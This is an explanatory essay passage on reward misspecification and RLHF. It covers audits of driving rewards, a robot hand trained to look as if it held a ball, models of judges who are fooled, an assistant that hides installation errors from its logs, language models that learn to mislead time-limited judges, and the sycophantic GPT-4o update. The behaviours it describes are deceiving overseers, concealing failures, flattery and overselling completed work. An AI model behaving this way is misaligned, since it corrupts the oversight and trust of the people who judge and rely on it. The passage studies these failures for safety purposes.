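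Participants could have answered correctly by submitting the target itself, 1 point for each step without hunger, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it. All but one participant added other bonuses or penalties. The error rates may not carry over to professional work, because participants had only an hour, seven of them were undergraduates, and this was a single toy task. But designers of real systems face much harder tasks and rarely have an exact target to check their reward against.

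### Driving rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) audited the rewards in 19 published papers on self-driving cars, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning conferences and journals. They studied ten of the papers in detail, usually with help from the papers' authors. They applied eight checks to the rewards. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, and failing any of the others is a warning.

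| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a style of driving instead of for outcomes? | 13 of 19 did, and arguably 2 more |
| Does it rank two drives in an order that people would reject? | 7 of 9 did |
| Does it accept more risk of a crash than people would? | 9 of 9 did |
| Has the trained car learned a loophole in it? | No blatant case, one subtle one |
| Does it leave out something that matters? | No count |
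| Does it count the same thing twice? | No count |
| Did its designers tune it by trial and error? | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
| Does the paper leave out part of the problem's definition? | 9 of 10 did |

The first check concerns shaping. For example, one reward penalized lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives normally until it crashes halfway with one that stays parked until time runs out. In a reward that Jianyu Chen and two colleagues published in 2019, a car earned up to 5 points per step for its speed, reaching the maximum at 5 metres per second. It lost 10 points for a crash, 1 for leaving its lane and 0.1 for every step, with ten steps to the second. On a 125-metre route at that speed, the crash comes after 12.5 seconds, or 125 steps,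 and the total is

125 × 5 − 125 × 0.1 − 10 − 1 = 601.5.

The parked car loses 0.1 on each of 500 steps, for a total of −50. This calculation leaves out the small discount that Chen's team applied to later rewards. With the discount, the crash still scores higher, at roughly 520 compared with −29 for parking.

The obvious patch is a larger penalty for crashing. If the designers had raised it from 10 to 1,000, the crash would score −388.5, parking −50 and a completed drive 1,225, which is the right order. But a car that completed 21% of its drives and crashed on the other 79% would average about −50, the same as staying parked, and a car with any better record would score higher by driving. Looking again at the same two drives would not reveal this problem, because it depends on how often the car crashes.

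The third check is to find this break-even point. The two rewards that had ranked crashing and parking correctly broke even at about one crash per kilometre and one per 110 metres. Even the strictest of the nine broke even at a crash rate 2,000 times the auditors' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The comparison is unfair for one of the nine, which was for a racing game, and the others covered short and sometimes difficult routes, but adjusting for this would probably make little difference to such a large gap.

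These rewards had satisfied their authors and passed peer review, yet a few lines of arithmetic were enough to find the wrong order, without training a car. Reviewers often lacked the numbers to do this, because only one of the ten papers studied in detail fully described the reward and the other settings that define the problem. The authors had the numbers, but most said they had adjusted the reward until they were satisfied with how the trained car drove, which doesn't directly check the order.

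That test can easily miss a reward that ranks outcomes in the wrong order. Under Chen's reward, a completed drive scores about twice as much as a crash, so training still favours arriving safely when the car can. Whether crashing ranks above parking matters when a safe drive is unlikely, as in a severe storm, when a sensible driver stays at home. A team that watched its cars only in ordinary conditions would have no reason to suspect a problem. Even when a trained car did crash often, readers usually couldn't tell whether the cause was the reward or inadequate training.

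Knox and colleagues suggest that trial and error also explains why they found no blatant loopholes, since designers would have noticed those and changed the reward to remove them. They did find a subtle one in the racing game, where the car kept to the middle of the track instead of taking a better racing line because the reward encouraged it to. The reward's designers had noticed this and reported it.

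Some of the low crash penalties may have been repairs. Early in training, when a car crashes on nearly every drive, a heavy penalty can teach it not to move at all. A designer who then cuts the penalty fixes this obvious failure but introduces one that is much harder to see. Knox and colleagues prefer to start with a low penalty and raise it to its proper level as the car improves. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers on self-driving cars still put too little emphasis on designing the reward.

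The auditors found only flaws they could recognise, so a reward that left out something none of them had thought of would have passed. They ran into this difficulty when they tried to write a reward for progress towards the destination. The natural formula, the share of the route covered, gives the same average score to a car that always stops halfway as to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though the auditors would much rather ride with the second.

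## A reward learned from approval: the robot hand that seemed to hold a ball

The auditors of driving rewards knew which of two rides they preferred but struggled to write a formula that matched their preferences. Learning a reward requires only the preferences. In the 2017 experiments at OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model to choices between pairs of short clips, made by people who needed no expertise. The researchers estimated that 5,000 choices take about five hours, or about 3.6 seconds each, and would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage.

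OpenAI's short account of the work, *Learning from human preferences*, reports that policies trained this way sometimes did better than policies trained on a task's usual reward, because the judges guided learning better than the reward's author had. It also warns that the method is only as good as the judges' sense of correct behaviour. The results came from simulated robots and Atari games, and one policy misled its judges even in these settings, which Dario Amodei, one of the researchers, described as very simple environments in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017).

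### A hand in front of the ball

In one task, a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball while the judges watched on video. Training produced a policy that put the hand between the camera and the ball, so the hand only appeared to be holding the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, write that the judges sometimes believed they were watching a grasp, so they approved.

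The policy didn't need a concept of judges or cameras to learn this. Suppose that early in training, an attempt to grasp the ball succeeds once in ten tries and visibly fails otherwise, while a hand hovering in front of the ball passes for a grasp in six clips out of ten. Hovering then gets approved six times as often, so training makes it more frequent, and the hand gets less practice at grasping. Making the hand more skilful would not solve the problem, because a real grasp gets no extra reward if the judges can't tell it from a good hover.

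The reward model predicted the judges' choices, as its designers wanted, but those choices were mistaken. This is the kind of fault that Casper and colleagues attribute to the human feedback.

OpenAI patched the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges see how far the hand was from the ball. OpenAI did not explain how the team noticed the trick. But a simulator has to track the positions of the hand and the ball, and a second camera at the side would have shown the gap. So the team could have recognised the failure earlier by looking from another angle, even though a judge fooled by the flat picture could not.

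Unlike the penalties in Yudkowsky's story about happiness, this patch removed the reason the trick scored well. The white lines helped the judges see depth, so they also stopped close variants of the trick. A penalty for holding the hand in front of the ball would have left the judges just as poor at seeing depth, and the policy might have learned to hold the hand behind the ball instead. However, the lines helped only with depth, so a grip hard enough to crush a real ball would have looked as good as before.

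### The software executive

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, treats the hand as a warning about RLHF as a whole. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, he calls the method "uniquely terrible" among proposals for making AI systems safe, because it is the only one he knows of that actively breaks the repair loop.

His analogy is a software executive who, worried about errors, pays developers for changes that reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard and docks their pay for changes that increase it. The developers soon stop their programs from issuing the messages, and the software fails silently. They may fix some bugs along the way, but customers still run into the same problems, and probably more over time, because nobody at the company can see what is going wrong.

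The executive uses the dashboard both to set the developers' pay and to find out how the software is doing. Once the pay incentive has corrupted the numbers, the executive has no other numbers to compare them with. RLHF likewise uses human approval both to train the system and to judge how well it is doing. People systematically overlook some problems, and training favours behaviour whose problems they miss. Wentworth adds that this can happen even when the system isn't very capable, and the robot hand example supports this.

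One of the failures he considers most likely is that an organisation trains away the problems it sees in its system without looking for their causes, and ends up with problems that are harder to notice. This could happen with any reward. A team that rewrites a formula after every bad result until it sees no more is also selecting for problems it overlooks. The designers of the driving rewards did much the same when they adjusted a formula until they liked how the car drove. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, makes a broader claim about rewards of every kind.

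If the loop itself selects for hidden problems, RLHF is less special than "uniquely terrible" suggests, and it differs from hand-writing a reward largely in pace. Participants in Booth and colleagues' study tried about four hand-written rewards in an hour, so their judgement shaped the reward about four times. At the speed Christiano and colleagues estimated, judges would make about 1,000 choices in an hour, and the reward model would then apply the pattern in those choices to every step of training. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but approval training clearly has far more opportunities to select for problems that people miss.

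Wentworth expects the reply that real organisations create such incentives all the time and humanity has survived them. He answers that large organisations are notorious for hiding problems, often unintentionally, and that the damage has stayed limited only because twentieth-century technology could hardly wipe out the species. The executive in the analogy also has a source of information that the developers don't control, because dissatisfied customers eventually leave. Whether an AI system's overseers have a similar source depends on the task.

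### Not knowing what to look for

The loop can also miss a failure when nothing has selected for hiding it. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an advanced language model to design a cheap fusion generator that fits in a garage. The design works, and the person shares the plans online, but the generator can easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have said so if asked, but the person never thought to ask. This is an unlisted failure, because the person would have understood the danger at once if told about it.

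His other example is harder to deal with. A medieval lord is at war with someone who knows how to make gunpowder. The lord watches the enemy's technologist run water through a pile of dung over a hole, then mix in coal and brimstone, in what looks like a strange ceremony. One AI adviser tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ceremony lets people see distant places. He would need to know a lot of chemistry to judge between them on the arguments alone. He could try making the powder himself, but he would be following instructions he doesn't understand from an adviser he has no reason to trust. He sees the powder being made but doesn't recognise the danger until the powder explodes.

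A failure can also go unnoticed because it takes time to appear. A laboratory test would have confirmed that leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but the harm to people took decades of large-scale use to become evident. None of these examples involves a learned reward, and a better formula or test suite would have helped only if its writer already knew what to include.

### The dispute over how much approval training hides

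One commenter on *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* objected that Wentworth had divided the possibilities too sharply into those where repair works and those where it fails. Approval training fixes some problems and hides others. The commenter suggested treating the quality of repair as a scale, with a threshold above which people stay safe. Approval training might improve the quality of repair, but it is unclear whether it can raise it past that threshold.

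Invented numbers can illustrate the dispute. Suppose a system has 80 failures that are easy to notice and 20 that are hard to notice. Approval training removes 60 of the easy ones and turns the other 20 into hard ones. The total has fallen from 100 to 40, but the number of hard-to-notice failures has doubled from 20 to 40. Approval training may well have been worth it if engineers would otherwise have left all 80 easy failures in place. But if they would have removed all 80 by other means, it has only added 20 hard-to-notice failures.

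Wentworth answered that commercial pressure gets easily noticed failures fixed whether or not safety researchers work on RLHF. Customers complain, engineers file bug reports, companies hire testers, and machine learning teams already collect bad cases and train models to avoid them. He concluded that safety researchers' work on RLHF would make no difference in a world where repair succeeds.

The commenter replied that there are worlds in between, where RLHF works only because researchers studied it in advance, or where it fails but early failures lead them to something better. Wentworth accepted that he was making a substantive assumption. He thinks such worlds are rare, because a modest amount of extra repair would seldom make the difference. He also put the probability that relying on the repair loop would fail for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people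 can, close to 1. The commenter noted that Wentworth had quoted Paul Christiano in support, though Christiano considers the effect far less important.

Much of this exchange is about how safety researchers should spend their time. The commenter's description of what approval training does to the remaining failures seems right, and Wentworth himself agrees that some problems do go away. Researchers have to measure how many failures the training hides and how bad they are, as some have done by checking how often trained language models mislead their judges.

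### What the judge believes happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, modeled the robot hand problem mathematically. In their model, a run of the system is a sequence of states, each of which includes everything true of the situation at that moment. The judge sees only observations, such as a video or a log file, and different runs can produce the same ones. The judge therefore assigns a probability to each possible run and gives a rating equal to the average value of those runs, weighted by probability.

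Each run now has two values. Its true value is what it would be worth to the judge if the judge knew everything. Its apparent value is what the judge takes it to be worth:

apparent value = the sum, over every run that could have taken place, of (the judge's belief in that run × its true value).

Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 and a hover is worth 0, and a judge looking at the front view is 70% sure that it shows a grasp. The apparent value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, whether the hand grasped the ball or hovered. The judge therefore overestimates a hover by 7 and underestimates a grasp by 3.

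The judge compares runs by the same rule as in Christiano and colleagues' method, but uses apparent values instead of true ones. Lang and colleagues show that, if each state always produces the same observation, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns these apparent values, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. The policy is then trained to get the highest average apparent value. This account assumes that judges never tire and calculate averages perfectly, so real judges could do at least as badly.

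The paper names two ways this can go wrong. Both compare a policy with a reference policy, normally the one that would be best for the judge. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if the judge overestimates it more than they overestimate the reference policy and its apparent value is also higher. The robot hand is an example. "Deceptive" here means only that training produces false beliefs in the judge because those beliefs raise the reward, whether or not the policy intends to deceive.

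A policy shows *overjustification* relative to a reference policy if its true value is lower but the judge underestimates that value by less. It gives up something valuable to make a better impression. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next, but uses the whole hour to explain the work. This leaves the adviser better informed but wastes most of the meeting.

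Their main theorem concerns a policy that is best by apparent value but not by true value. If it is compared with a policy that is best by true value but not by apparent value, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. The reason is a piece of bookkeeping. For any policy, on average,

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate.

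The trained policy has a higher apparent value but a lower true value, so its overestimate must be larger or its underestimate must be smaller. A larger overestimate with a higher apparent value is called deceptive inflation, and a smaller underestimate with a lower true value is called overjustification.

### Installing software out of sight

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant installs software on a user's computer. It first installs the drivers for a graphics chip, which always succeeds. It can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the chip, but this may fail. The judge sees only a log. The assistant can add a short instruction to its command that keeps error messages out of the log, while a successful installation still appears there.

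Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10. The judge deducts 5 points for a failed attempt, or 6 if the assistant hid the error. If the log ends after the drivers, the judge can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed, and hid the error.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and a judge who sees the short log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. A failure that the assistant reports is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and the judge scores it correctly. A hidden failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5, but the judge scores it −2, the average of −5 and the 1 point for stopping after the drivers. The judge therefore rates a hidden failure 2 points higher than a reported one, although it is worth 1 point less.

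The table gives the average value of each policy in this case and in a second case where CUDA installs only one time in ten and the judge is 90% sure that a short log means a hidden failure.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True value (50% success) | Apparent value (50% success) | True value (10% success) | Apparent value (10% success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
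| tries CUDA and reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When installing CUDA succeeds half the time, the assistant should try the installation and report any error. Training instead picks the policy that hides errors, because its apparent value is 4.5. The judge overestimates that policy's value by 1.5 points, so this is deceptive inflation.

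A more suspicious judge would prevent it. A judge with suspicion p rates a hidden failure at 1 − 6p. Hiding is worthwhile if this rating is above −4, which happens when p is below 5/6, or about 83%. A judge who penalized hiding more heavily could prevent it with less suspicion. If the penalty for hiding an error were 15 extra points instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 25%, because the same suspicion would lower the rating more.

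But suspicion can also lead to a bad policy. When CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. The judge is now so suspicious of short logs that it scores stopping at −4.4. Training therefore picks the policy that tries CUDA openly and usually fails, which leaves the judge 3.5 points worse off on average than stopping would. The attempt mainly shows that the assistant isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, and it occurs even though the judge sees exactly what happened in every run.

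In this second case, no level of suspicion in the judge leads training to the right policy. An assistant that hides errors leaves the same short log as one that stopped, except when the installation succeeds, and then the log looks much better. So trying CUDA and hiding the errors looks better on average than stopping, as long as there is any chance of success. Making the judge more suspicious only moves training from deceptive inflation to overjustification.

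In another example, the assistant has to install Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves nothing in the log. If the judge is 90% sure that a silent log means success, training produces a policy that misleads the judge by never installing NumPy and still gets credit for it. If the judge is only 10% sure, the resulting policy installs NumPy but prints a long output that the judge would rather not read.

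Lang and colleagues also trained small reward models on the choices of a simulated judge, and the resulting policies almost always matched these calculations. The experiments don't show how often real judges are in this position. An assistant that works through thousands of log lines is harder to judge than one that runs three commands, though a real judge could ask for the full log.

### Recovering what the judge wanted

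If the training system knew what the judge believed, it could correct for the judge's mistakes. When a judge approves of a hovering hand because they think it is grasping the ball, their approval shows that grasping is good. The system could then reward grasping instead of hovering.

Lang and colleagues tested this in four versions of the installation examples, giving the training system the simulated judge's exact beliefs. Standard training picked the wrong policy in all four, and the corrected version picked the right one in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the judge's choices were not enough to fully determine what the judge valued.

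The ambiguity arises because a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. A system can infer only the average value of these two kinds of success from the judge's choices. If the judge thinks they are equally likely, values of 10 for each fit the choices, but so do values of 0 for an open success and 20 for one with error messages switched off. A system that settled on the second pair would learn to switch off error messages, even with a perfect model of the judge's beliefs. The NumPy example had no such ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues prove that without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the values.

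Nobody could write down a real judge's beliefs about every possible sequence of states, so Lang and Forré replace them with beliefs about features, such as whether a piece of code works or has a security hole. The judge gives each feature a weight, and the rating is the total weight of the features the judge believes are present. This approach also covers judges who see everything but don't understand it, such as a reader who can't tell whether a mathematical proof is correct.

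In one of their examples, a human judge rates blocks of code and misses a security hole in one of them. Suppose working code is worth 5 points to the judge and a security hole is worth −20. The judge gives the flawed block 5 points, although its true value is −15. If the judge notices no security holes in the other blocks either, the ratings are compatible with any weight for security holes, including +20, which would lead a system to write insecure code on purpose.

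The problem disappears if the data include one more block, where the judge notices a security hole and rates the block −15. The system can work out that a security hole is worth −15 − 5 = −20. It can then apply this weight to the first block and correct the judge's rating from 5 to −15, although the judge still thinks that block is fine.

More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the value of every run if each run's true features can be produced by adding and subtracting combinations of features that the judge believed were present in some observation. Other knowledge can fill some gaps, such as knowing that people dislike one feature exactly as much as they like another. But if judges never recognise a feature, and nothing else is known about how they value it, their ratings give no information about its value.

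This result implies that a belief model can help with a hidden failure only if judges recognise that failure in some cases, because the model applies their verdict in those cases to the ones they miss. It couldn't help with the scrap of paper with the phone number, for example, if nobody had ever pointed out that litter can have something important written on it.

The method also requires a lot of knowledge. To correct the rating of the flawed block, the system must know that the block has a security hole and that the judge thinks it doesn't. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to estimate both, and show that a belief model can be somewhat inexact if it is flexible enough to represent the true one. Their paper is theoretical, and they present this as a proposal for others to test.

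### The learning and the camera

The robot hand would probably have learned the same trick without a reward model. If people had watched and scored every attempt, hovering would have earned just as much approval. A hand-written reward calculated from the same flat picture could also have failed, for instance by giving points whenever the hand overlapped the ball in the image. But a formula that used the simulator's exact positions would have given nothing for hovering, and judges who had seen those positions would have given nothing either. The information available to the scorer, whether a person or a program, mattered most.

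The reasoning behind the theorem of Lang and colleagues supports this, because it doesn't depend on the apparent value coming from a person. Any score measured on the same scale as the true value can take its place. If training on that score produces a worse policy, the score must overrate that policy more than the better one, or underrate it less. The CoastRunners score, for example, overrated a boat that drove in circles. A program, like a person, can also have a restricted view. Lang and Forré cite an experiment in which a simulated overseer could not tell whether an agent had reached a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad), and the agent learned to approach the ghost.

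The reward model repeated the judges' mistakes throughout a long training run, but it didn't create them. Approval training does make the result harder to check. Watching the boat was enough to reveal its failure. Showing the video of the hand to more people like the judges would have been a poor test, because they would often have made the same mistake.

Overseers can get a better test by using information that the judges didn't have. A team could train the hand on judgements from the front camera and keep a side camera for testing, which would expose the hover. If the team then retrained the hand using the side camera's footage, and repeated this until neither camera showed anything wrong, the side camera would gradually stop being an independent test. The policy would have to look right from two angles instead of one, which is harder, but neither camera could show any failure that remained.

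## Human judges of language models

Much of what language models write takes longer to check than whether a robot hand is holding a ball, which anyone can see from the side. If training on approval favours errors that judges overlook, the wrong answers a model still gives after training should fool people more often than its earlier wrong answers did. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to measure this systematically with human judges.

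### Three minutes for an answer, ten for a program

In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and wrote an argument for its choice. The judges were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They saw the text, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers knew the right answers because three to five people had worked out each one without a time limit.

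In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve difficult puzzles. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct if it passed all the official tests for its puzzle, which averaged about 34 per puzzle.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One was fitted to people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two chatbots. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they based the reward for programs on how their judges worked. The judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple test cases per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward agreed with a judge's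 verdicts almost as well as a second judge did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

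Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The last column gives the false-positive rate for only the questions or puzzles that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from harder questions. In the first row, the judges' error rate after training was 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The judges tried just as hard when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model, without knowing which version they were judging, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Most judges made more errors after the model was trained (between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the task and reward), so a few gullible people did not cause the result.

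As a check, the researchers also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and the false-positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the larger rise came from the imperfect rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

The programming result is relevant to whether hidden failures are peculiar to learned rewards, since its reward came from a program, not a reward model. Training on that reward still produced code that fooled people, because the program checked about as little as they did.

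### What the convincing errors had in common

People in a hurry look for quick signs of error, and training removed many of those signs but left the errors. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes switched from one answer to the other or quoted passages irrelevant to the question. After training, the arguments were consistent, their invented evidence looked relevant, and any gaps in the reasoning were harder to spot. One judge accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

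The programs changed in a similar way. Judges often began by looking for lines that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote fewer of them. Its incorrect programs also had a more tangled structure, so judges gave up reading them and relied on a few tests. For one puzzle, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test a judge wrote. The program written after training passed only 26.8% of the official tests but passed every test the judge wrote.

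Training removed the errors that judges catch most easily, much as repeated repairs would, although no engineer had patched anything between the two versions. The official tests and the untimed readers identified all the remaining errors, but the people whose approval the training had imitated found them hard to recognise in the time they had.

Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check a few outputs are human judges too, and may conclude that the model has improved. An automatic detector that examines a model's internal activity did little better than guessing on this model. The same detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code after a trigger.

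### The missing stories

There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. The judges had three minutes for texts of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which most people would need around a quarter of an hour to read. They were already wrong about four times in ten before any training. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters. A larger model might earn more reward by being right more often or by arguing better when it is wrong, and the study can't show which.

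Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) raised a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had planned to build on the study but found problems in its code. During training, the code cut the stories down to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the questions. The reward models received none of the story, only the question, the two answers and the argument. So the model being trained could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't check its answer against the story, which left sounding convincing as almost the only way to raise the reward.

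Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers defended this as part of the design, because people with limited time can't check a long document either. The critics replied that the design imitated earlier work in which judges who couldn't read the whole story had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. They also complained that the paper never mentioned the missing stories. A table in its appendix does list what the reward models received, and the story is not on it, but a reader could easily miss the significance of that.

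The critics then retrained the question-answering model with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

This is strong evidence that ordinary training can improve accuracy when the scorer has the information it needs, but weaker evidence about what had gone wrong before. When the critics removed the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing stories can't fully explain the earlier fall. The critics also counted a result as reward hacking only if accuracy fell. That excludes the main effect Wen and colleagues reported, in which a model becomes more persuasive without becoming more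 accurate.

The study with human judges was not repeated on the retrained model, so it is unknown whether its remaining errors were easier or harder to catch. Even if they were harder, judges could miss slightly fewer in total because the model made fewer errors. Suppose judges approve 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original study. At 49% accuracy before training, 51 answers in 100 are wrong and judges approve about 24 of them. At 72% accuracy afterwards, 28 are wrong and judges approve about 20.

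The programming result has held up better so far. The code cut off the puzzle's description in about a third of cases, and it limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But most descriptions were complete, and nobody has retrained that model without those limits.

Together, the study and the critique support a narrower claim than the original title. Training against a scorer that can't check correctness can produce errors that fool hurried people, including those who have the source text in front of them. Nobody has measured how often normal RLHF does this. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which Fluri also co-wrote, argues that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in AI systems need better evidence before people base critical safety decisions on them.

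*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found a similar effect with language models as the judges. Training a model to satisfy three AI judges at once raised the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted from 41.2% to 73.3%, while its true accuracy stayed the same. A fourth judge, which was not used in training, also accepted more of the wrong answers, 85% instead of 56%. Adding more judges of the same kind therefore gave little protection.

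But when the researchers had a judge commit to its own answer before assessing the model's, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers in a small audit. The judge could already solve the problems, but seeing a proposed answer first had misled it. People might also judge better if they answered first, though this would take them longer and the experiment did not test it.

### The flattering update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can reward misleading behaviour, and say this has already happened in products, through feedback from users rather than paid judges. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew it a few days later.

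The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. In Lambert's example, a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had put too much weight on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the reward in more detail. OpenAI scores responses on several things, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had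 weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. A small number of users also tried it and seemed to like it. That trial measured success partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that supplied the new reward.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company relied on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

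The public noticed the problem within a few days. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and says it was clear by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The programmer Simon Willison called it "a big story" and had already heard from several journalists who wanted to cover it.

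This failure came from approval, yet people readily recognised it. OpenAI had a written rule against it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, had an entire section on sycophancy. OpenAI knew that models could flatter people but had not checked this one for it. A set of conversations in which users proposed bad plans would probably have exposed the problem before release.

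OpenAI restored the old model and said it would also add tests for sycophancy, give long-term satisfaction more weight, and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. The last change matters most for failures that nobody has listed, because a tester can have good reason to suspect a problem before anyone has written a test for it.

### Overselling the work

Besides flattering the user, a model can give a flattering account of its own work. It might claim to have checked a fact when it hadn't, or describe an unfinished program as complete. A user who reads only the summary may approve the work, just as a judge who saw a clean log approved the failed software installation.

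*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some evidence that approval training encourages this kind of language. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test of an AI shopping assistant, four kinds of misleading language became much more common: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to give a false impression. In a second test, on political topics, unverified claims and misleading true statements rose by only about 4%, and vague wording by almost 10%. The study counted misleading language rather than unfinished tasks, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for how often models exaggerate what they have done.

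There is also evidence that current models do less to conceal their mistakes than some people had feared. In an online discussion in 2026, two AI safety researchers agreed that today's models will generally admit to a mistake when asked directly. One had seen recent Claude models make their mistakes less visible, perhaps partly on purpose, but had seen no serious attempts at a cover-up. That researcher had expected models this prone to reward hacking to conceal more. These are impressions rather than measurements, and the researchers could have missed rare cases. If they are right, a judge can uncover some hidden failures in a few seconds by asking "Did you finish this?", but those failures may stay hidden from a user who doesn't ask.

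### Time, expertise and the number of outputs

The time available to a judge probably explains much of the difference between the wrong answers and the flattery. A reader can tell without looking anything up that "That's incredibly powerful" is a bad response to someone who feels like a god. To reject an invented statistic attributed to a long article, the reader has to search the article to confirm that the statistic isn't there. Extra time would help far more with the second task, although Wen and colleagues did not try longer limits.

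Expertise helps less straightforwardly. The student programmers could write tests, but training had prepared the model for tests like theirs. A specialist who tried harder cases would have found more of the faults. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something that the trial users had missed, but they could not yet say exactly what. Their judgment would have prevented the release only if the company had given it more weight than the users' approval.

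Some failures are also easier to notice when someone reads many outputs together. Suppose the old GPT-4o praised bad plans 20% of the time and the new one 60%. A single user who received praise could not tell which version had written it, and might well have liked it. Someone who read replies to 20 bad plans would expect about four compliments from the old version and twelve from the new one. Sharing conversations online let people make that comparison.

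When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training for the question-answering experiment, their models chose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the questions. This was the first sign of trouble. A judge who has three minutes and one persuasive argument for B has no reason to be suspicious, but anyone who sees a hundred answers, nearly all of them B, can spot the problem without reading a single story. From the list, they can tell only that the model isn't choosing its answers properly, and they would still have to read the stories to find out which answers are wrong.

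## Reward models repaired and optimised again

Once engineers notice a pattern such as the long run of Bs, they can correct the reward model and train a new policy on it. If repairs tend to leave other failures behind, the new policy should find different ways to get a high reward without doing the task well. In 2026 several research groups tested this on language models, where a reward model can have many biases at once and benchmarks already exist for some of them.

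### Where the biases come from

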